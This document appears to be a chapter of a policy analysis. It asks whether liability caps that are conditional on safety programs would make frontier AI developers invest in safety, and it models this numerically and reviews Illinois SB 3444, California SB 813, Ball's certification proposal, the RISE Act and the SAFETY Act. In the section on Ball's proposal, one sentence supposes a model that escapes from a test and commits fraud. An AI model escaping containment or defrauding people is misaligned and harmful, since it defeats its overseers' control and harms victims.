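An insurer can reward a careful developer with a lower premium, but a legislature can offer a larger reward by capping damages only for developers that have specified safeguards. Defenders of such caps hope that developers would then pay for safety to limit what they might owe. That would depend on how much developers could lose without the cap and what they must do to qualify for it.

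### What the offer is worth to a developer

Suppose a law imposes strict liability but caps it at $20 billion for any developer that runs the safety program in the running example. A developer that could pay $100 billion expects to pay 1% of that sum, or $1 billion a year, if it skips the program. If it runs the program, it expects to pay 0.5% of $20 billion, or $0.1 billion a year. The program is worth $0.9 billion a year to the developer. It would be worth $0.5 billion under strict liability with no cap, and $0.1 billion if every developer got the cap whether or not it ran the program.

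In general, let M be the most a firm could pay and C the cap. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of catastrophe without the safeguard and p₁ the chance with it. The safeguard is worth

p₀ · M − p₁ · C = (p₀ − p₁) · M + p₁ · (M − C)

The term (p₀ − p₁) · M is what the safeguard would save the firm if no cap were offered, and p₁ · (M − C) is the reward for qualifying for the cap. For the developer with $100 billion, the reward is $0.4 billion a year.

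| Most the firm could pay | Value of the program, plain strict liability | Value if the program earns a $20 billion cap | Does the firm buy it for $1.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | No |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $1.9 billion | Only with the offer |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $4.9 billion | Yes, with or without the offer |

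A $20 billion cap conditional on safeguards is worthless to a firm that could pay only $20 billion, because bankruptcy already limits its losses to that amount. The cap gives a firm a reason to adopt the safeguards only if the firm could lose more without it. Defenders of the cap therefore can't claim both that it costs victims nothing, because developers couldn't pay more anyway, and that developers would pay for safeguards to get it.

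The offer changes the decision about the $1.5 billion program for firms that could pay between $160 billion and $300 billion in damages. Anthropic may be one of these firms, based on the earlier estimates of what victims could recover. OpenAI would still refuse, but it would buy some cheaper measures that it currently has no reason to buy.

Victims as a group can gain from the offer even though they collect less after a catastrophe. If the firm with $200 billion skips the program, expected harm is $5 billion a year, of which victims expect to collect $2 billion. If it runs the program to earn the cap, expected harm falls to $2.5 billion a year, of which they expect to collect $0.1 billion. Their expected uncompensated loss therefore falls from $3 billion a year to $2.4 billion. The firm with $500 billion would have run the program anyway, so the offer only reduces what its victims expect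 to collect, from $2.5 billion a year to $0.1 billion.

These figures assume strict liability. The offer is worth much less under negligence, because a developer that a court considers careful already owes nothing. Suppose the developer with $100 billion sees a 60% chance that a court would find it careless if it skipped the program, and a 20% chance if it ran the program. The program is then worth $0.5 billion a year without the offer and $0.58 billion with it. A conditional cap therefore makes most sense in exchange for strict liability, which American developers mostly don't face today.

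### Requiring the safeguard directly

A legislature could order developers to run the program. The developer with $100 billion would comply if skipping the program cost it more than $1 billion a year in expected penalties, because running it also saves $0.5 billion in expected damages. If the regulator had an even chance of catching a violation, the yearly fine would have to exceed $2 billion for that developer and $2.8 billion for the one with only $20 billion. The developer with $20 billion could pay its fine because the regulator would collect before any catastrophe.

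Existing penalties are far smaller. California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, allows at most $1 million per violation. A regulator that could block a release would not need such large fines.

Once a legal duty works, adding a cap does not improve safety further. It only saves the developer with $100 billion another $0.4 billion a year, at its victims' expense.

But officials have to know which safeguards to require. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. Frontier developers understand their models better than officials do, which favors liability, but their assets are limited and harm is difficult to trace to a model, which favors regulation.

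Liability and regulation each make up for the other's weaknesses, so economists have mostly recommended using both. In a companion paper of the same year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell studied firms whose risks differ in ways a regulator can't see. The best policy sets a minimum standard for everyone and relies on liability to make the riskier firms do more. The standard can then be lower than it would need to be under regulation alone.

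An AI example shows why the liability has to remain. Suppose two developers both meet the legal minimum, but one still has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe and the other a 0.2% chance. The regulator can't tell which is which. Closer monitoring would cost either developer $0.6 billion a year and halve its remaining risk. That would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year at the riskier developer but only $0.5 billion at the safer one, which is less than the monitoring costs.

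If two developers each have $100 billion at stake, monitoring saves the riskier one $1 billion a year in damages and the safer one $0.1 billion. Only the riskier developer buys it, which is the right result. If both get a $20 billion cap for meeting the minimum safeguards, monitoring saves the riskier developer only $0.2 billion a year, so it stops buying it. Shavell warned in 1984 that if compliance protected firms from lawsuits, none would do more than the rules required, although some should.

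In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson found that under negligence, a firm that can't predict what a court will demand may take too little care, and that a minimum safety standard corrects this. The standard should be lower when firms also face liability. Schmitz showed in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (2000) that combining the two can be worthwhile when firms differ in wealth, because the standard restrains firms too poor to be deterred by lawsuits, while liability leads richer firms to do more.

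This research supports adding a safety standard to liability. A conditional cap instead gives up some liability in exchange for the standard, which is a good trade only if the standard requires most of the precautions worth taking.

### Illinois SB 3444

The best-known proposal of this kind for catastrophic AI harm, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have required very little of developers. In return, it would have shielded them from all liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would not have shielded a developer if a human hacker had directed its model throughout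 an attack.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The protocol had to summarize how the developer tested for dangerous capabilities, what it did to reduce risks, and whether it used outside evaluators, but a developer could have answered that it used none. The bill set no maximum level of risk for a model, and developers could redact trade secrets. They could also skip the documents for a new model if they didn't foresee a material difference from one they had already evaluated.

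Nobody had to check any of this before the shield applied. After a catastrophe, victims could have argued in court that the developer hadn't followed its protocol, but the text required developers to follow it only "prior to the release", so one that stopped monitoring its model a month later might have kept its protection. The Oil Pollution Act is much stricter: an oil company loses its cap if it causes a spill by breaking a federal safety rule.

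A developer that qualified through an agreement with a federal agency would have had to give the agency access to its models for evaluation, but the agency would not have had to find them safe.

The thresholds also meant that a careless developer that met the conditions would have owed $900 million for an accident that destroyed $900 million of property, but nothing for one that destroyed $1.1 billion. For accidents above the threshold, a developer with $100 billion would have gained up to $1 billion a year from the shield in return for producing some documents. The safety program would then not have reduced the damages it owed, unless a court would have considered skipping the program reckless.

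Many developers would have had to write most of these documents anyway. California requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the legislative digest in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). SB 3444 even accepted compliance with another state's similar rules. The shield would therefore have added almost no safety for a developer already covered by California's law.

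OpenAI supported the bill. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach focused on reducing the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified that states were creating a patchwork of inconsistent requirements and called for a federal framework. That is a reasonable complaint about state safety rules, but it doesn't explain why a developer should owe nothing for a catastrophe it carelessly caused.

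WIRED first reported that Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). He slightly overstated the protection, because reckless developers would still have been liable. But Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that recklessness and intent are unusual tests for highly dangerous activities, where fault typically doesn't matter, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

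The bill never came to a vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

Illinois instead imposed a direct duty through SB 315, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that annual outside audits will begin in 2028. The attorney general can enforce the law, but individuals can't sue over a breach of it. This limit on lawsuits is much narrower than the one in SB 3444, which would have stopped victims from suing over the catastrophe itself.

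### Ball's certification proposal

Dean Ball's proposal for private certification would require more of developers in exchange for narrower protection. A certified developer would have to meet the certifier's technical standards and pass an audit every year. It would be protected only from liability for other people's misuse of its models, so it would still be liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped from a test and committed fraud.

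A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier could withdraw the protection if the developer broke the standards. Ball also wants the government to be able to revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would remove protection from every developer that used that certifier. He hopes this would stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

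Ball defends the shield partly by comparing AI to electricity and telephones. If a swindler defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. He argues that intelligence has even more uses, so a developer could in principle foresee almost any harm that people do with it. He also objects that judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, and that victims tend to sue the richest company involved, whether or not it is most to blame.

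The comparison is limited because a power company can't see what a customer does with electricity, while a developer that runs its own model can monitor requests and refuse dangerous ones. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. If a user asks a model for help with a pathogen, the developer may be the only company able to block the request.

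Ball's criticism of lawsuits as a way to compensate people is stronger. He reports that victims receive about half of the money paid in tort cases, compared with about 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But the vaccine program pays victims from a tax on each dose, and regulators must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it. Ball's proposal uses private audits instead of government approval and doesn't set up a compensation fund.

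One of several weaker versions Ball suggests would shield developers only from misuse claims below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. This would preserve much more of the incentive to prevent catastrophes. Suppose the developer with $100 billion expects to pay $0.3 billion a year for misuse below the threshold. If running the safety program removed those claims, the program would be worth $0.8 billion a year, nearly as much as under the conditional $20 billion cap, and the developer would still have its whole $100 billion at stake in a catastrophe. SB 3444 did the reverse, leaving small harms under ordinary law and excusing the largest. The drawback of Ball's version is that victims of misuse below the threshold would lose their claims.

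### How California SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 began as a similar plan but ended without any immunity. Fathom, a group that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. The March 2025 version would have required the state attorney general to designate private certifiers. Certification of a model would have been a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

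This defense went further than Ball's. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), it would have covered developers, businesses that deploy a model, and end users, even if they were negligent. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified driving software and puts its cars on public roads anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued either the company or the developer.

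The California Senate Judiciary Committee also pointed out that a business would have had good reason not to examine a certified model for dangers, since ignorance would help it deny causing harm intentionally. SB 3444's recklessness test has a milder form of the same problem, because a developer is reckless only if it disregards a risk it knows about.

Trial lawyers argued that the defense was unnecessary because a developer that met good certifiers' standards could already tell a court so. They also argued that victims shouldn't lose their rights if the standards were poor. Supporters, including academics, thought government agencies would adapt too slowly and that independent experts could keep the standards current.

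Industry groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague, and TechNet, a technology trade group, worried that the certifiers would underrepresent industry views. So companies may oppose a liability shield if they distrust the people who would decide whether they qualify.

In April 2025, the author agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. Such a presumption decides the issue unless the other side offers evidence against it. This one would probably have changed few cases, because the victim in a negligence suit already has to prove that the developer was careless, and the amendment let any admissible contrary evidence overcome the presumption.

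By January 2026, the main provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) no longer included even that. TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final law has the state designate qualified auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit of that model is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the phrase's exact meaning unclear but suggests courts may count an audit in the developer's favor.

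Suppose a developer has $100 billion, and an audit would lower the chance that a court finds it careless from 60% to 50%. If the developer's risk stayed at 1% a year, the audit would save it $0.1 billion a year in expected damages, enough to pay for a thorough audit. Because the law has no cap, a careless developer would still owe everything it could pay. The legal benefit is too uncertain to persuade a company to buy a $1.5 billion program, but the law doesn't weaken the company's other reasons for buying one.

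Newsom then issued an executive order that moved the law's main deadline forward to May 2027. He also asked for recommendations on placing auditors inside frontier developers' offices and on a government-verified "kill switch", according to Mondaq. Both would be direct safeguards that don't depend on capping developers' liability.

### The RISE Act and the SAFETY Act

The federal RISE Act of 2025 would also limit developers' liability in exchange for disclosure. A developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it tested a model and what the model can't do reliably, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell doctors, lawyers and other professionals about known failures and keep this information current, but no official would approve the documents.

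Disclosure is more useful here than in SB 3444, because a doctor who knows that a model misreads certain scans can check them. Similarly, a prescription drug manufacturer can meet its legal duty to warn by informing the doctor. But this protection works only when a professional stands between the model and the person it might hurt, and in most catastrophes nobody would.

The closest American precedent for a true conditional cap is the SAFETY Act of 2002. After the September 11 attacks, companies feared that selling anti-terrorism products, such as bomb detectors, could ruin them if a product failed. Under the Act, the Department of Homeland Security reviews whether a product is safe and effective and decides how much insurance the seller must carry. If terrorists attack, the seller's liability can't exceed that insurance, and victims can't win punitive damages.

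This design fixes two weaknesses of SB 3444. A government agency examines the product before the cap applies, and the insurance provides some money for victims. But the department can't require so much insurance that the product's price rises unreasonably. If the same rule applied to frontier AI, the cap might be close to the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly has, which is less than a thousandth of the harm in the running example.

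The risks also differ, because a frontier model can itself create the danger, while a bomb detector that fails usually has not. More bomb detectors probably make the world safer. The precedent therefore fits AI tools that defend against attacks, such as software that finds security flaws for hospitals, better than it fits the general-purpose models behind them.

Courts have had little chance to test the Act. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the site, argued that the Act protected it because its security contractor had federal certification. It sued many of the survivors to get a ruling, but settled for about $800 million before a court decided the point.

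| Design | What a developer must do | Who checks before protection applies | What it gets | How it can lose the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and report, and follow the protocol before release | Nobody | No liability for critical harms | Intentional or reckless conduct |
| Ball's proposal | Meet technical standards and pass yearly audits | Licensed private bodies | No tort liability for others' misuse | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or loss of certification |
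| SB 813, March 2025 | Have the model certified | Private bodies designated by the state | Complete defense to injury and property claims | Intentional misconduct or loss of certification |
| SB 813, as signed | Nothing, since audits are optional | Auditors, if the developer hires one | An audit counts as evidence | No special protection to lose |
| RISE Act | Publish documents and warn professionals | Nobody | Immunity for certain errors in professional work | Fraud, knowing misrepresentation or outdated documents |
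| SAFETY Act | Show that an anti-terrorism product works, and insure it | Homeland Security | Cap equal to the required insurance | Fraud, or a major change to the product |

### Precautions beyond the standard

Once a developer has earned a cap by meeting a safety standard, it has little reason to exceed that standard, even if the standard is demanding. Suppose the developer with $100 billion runs the safety program and could then halve the remaining 0.5% risk with a second measure. The second measure would prevent $1.25 billion of expected harm a year, but under the $20 billion cap it would save the developer only $0.05 billion in expected damages, compared with $0.25 billion without a cap. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made the same objection to SB 813, which it thought would turn certification into a ceiling on safety instead of a floor.

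Lawmakers could restore the incentive by lowering the cap in steps. If the safety program alone earned a $60 billion cap and adding the second measure lowered it to $20 billion, the second measure would again be worth $0.25 billion a year. The program alone would be worth $0.7 billion, still more than if no cap were offered. But the law would have to identify the second measure in advance, and the most useful precautions may be ones nobody has thought of yet.

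Removing the cap for gross negligence helps with precautions that the standard leaves out. Suppose the developer thought there was a 30% chance that a court would find skipping the second measure grossly negligent. Taking the measure would then save the developer $0.17 billion a year. The clause recovers more than half of the lost incentive in this case, but it would do little for a new technique whose value other developers still doubted.

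Standards also go out of date. Suppose the safety program halves the risk from today's models but cuts the risk from the next generation only from 1% to 0.9%, while an improved version would cut it to 0.5%. If the old program still qualified the developer for the $20 billion cap, the public would get almost no added safety in return. Improving the program would reduce the developer's expected liability by $0.08 billion a year, compared with $0.4 billion without a cap.

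Certification can expire, and Ball's yearly audits are a sensible start. But he notes that developers update their models almost weekly, so a certifier would have to decide which changes matter. A law modeled on the SAFETY Act would face the same problem, because the Act's protection ends when a seller significantly changes its product. Some dangers may also appear only after release. The safest rule would suspend the cap when a developer releases a more capable model and restore it once an outside evaluator has approved that model.

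### Developers that choose their own auditors

Certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. Weil therefore prefers insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Under Ball's proposal, all of a bad certifier's customers could lose their liability protection, which is meant to discourage leniency but may be too weak.

Suppose a lenient certifier approves six developers that each save $1.5 billion a year by skipping the safety program. Five of them together have about a 5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that would make the certifier lose its license. If the sixth then went a year without the cap's protection, with $100 billion at stake, it would expect to pay another $1 billion in damages. At a 5% chance, that adds only about $50 million a year to its expected costs. The threat of losing the cap would be stronger if victims could also sue over the catastrophe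 that exposed the certifier.

Changing who chooses and pays the auditor may work better. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own environmental auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants in this group reduced their pollution.

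Random rechecks would be harder in AI because the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. But a legislature could still stop developers from choosing their auditors. The signed version of SB 813 only partly limits developers' influence over auditors. It bans payments that depend on an audit's result but lets the developer pay the auditor, according to GovBuddy's copy of the text.

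### When a conditional cap is better than uncapped liability

A conditional cap changes a firm's decision about a safeguard that costs x a year only if

(p₀ − p₁) · M < x < p₀ · M − p₁ · C

Offering a liability cap in exchange for a safeguard changes the firm's decision only if the safeguard is too expensive for the firm to buy without the offer but cheap enough for it to buy with the offer. The safeguard must also benefit society enough to justify its cost, and someone the developer doesn't control must be able to verify that it works.

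For the firm with $200 billion, the $1.5 billion program meets these conditions, and society gains $1 billion a year when the firm runs it. Ignoring what the firm would save by neglecting other precautions, that gain would disappear if the cap led to such neglect and raised the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. The offer is therefore most useful when one known safeguard removes most of the risk, as a reliable test for a particular dangerous capability might. Frontier AI doesn't seem to have many safeguards like that yet.

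A legal duty to run the program would usually be better still, because the firm would keep its full $200 billion at stake. The case for a conditional cap is strongest when full liability would keep a useful model off the market. In the earlier example, a model brings $6 billion a year in benefits, and the developer keeps $3.5 billion of that. An unconditional $20 billion cap led the developer to release the model without the safety program, and society gained $1 billion a year. If the cap depended on the program, the developer would pay $1.5 billion for the program and expect $0.1 billion in damages. It would release the model with the program in place, and society would gain $2 billion a year.

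A conditional cap is worse than uncapped liability when the condition is mostly paperwork, because the developer gets the cap without reducing the risk. It is also worse when a developer rich enough to buy the safeguard anyway uses the cap to avoid paying victims and stops looking for further precautions. Google and Microsoft might be in this position.

The cap can also be more generous than it needs to be. The highest cap that would still persuade a firm to adopt the safeguard is

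C = (p₀ · M − x)/p₁

For the firm with $200 billion and the $1.5 billion program, this is $100 billion. The firm would still adopt the program under a slightly lower cap, and victims could collect nearly five times as much as under a $20 billion cap. Further precautions would also be worth nearly five times as much to the firm.
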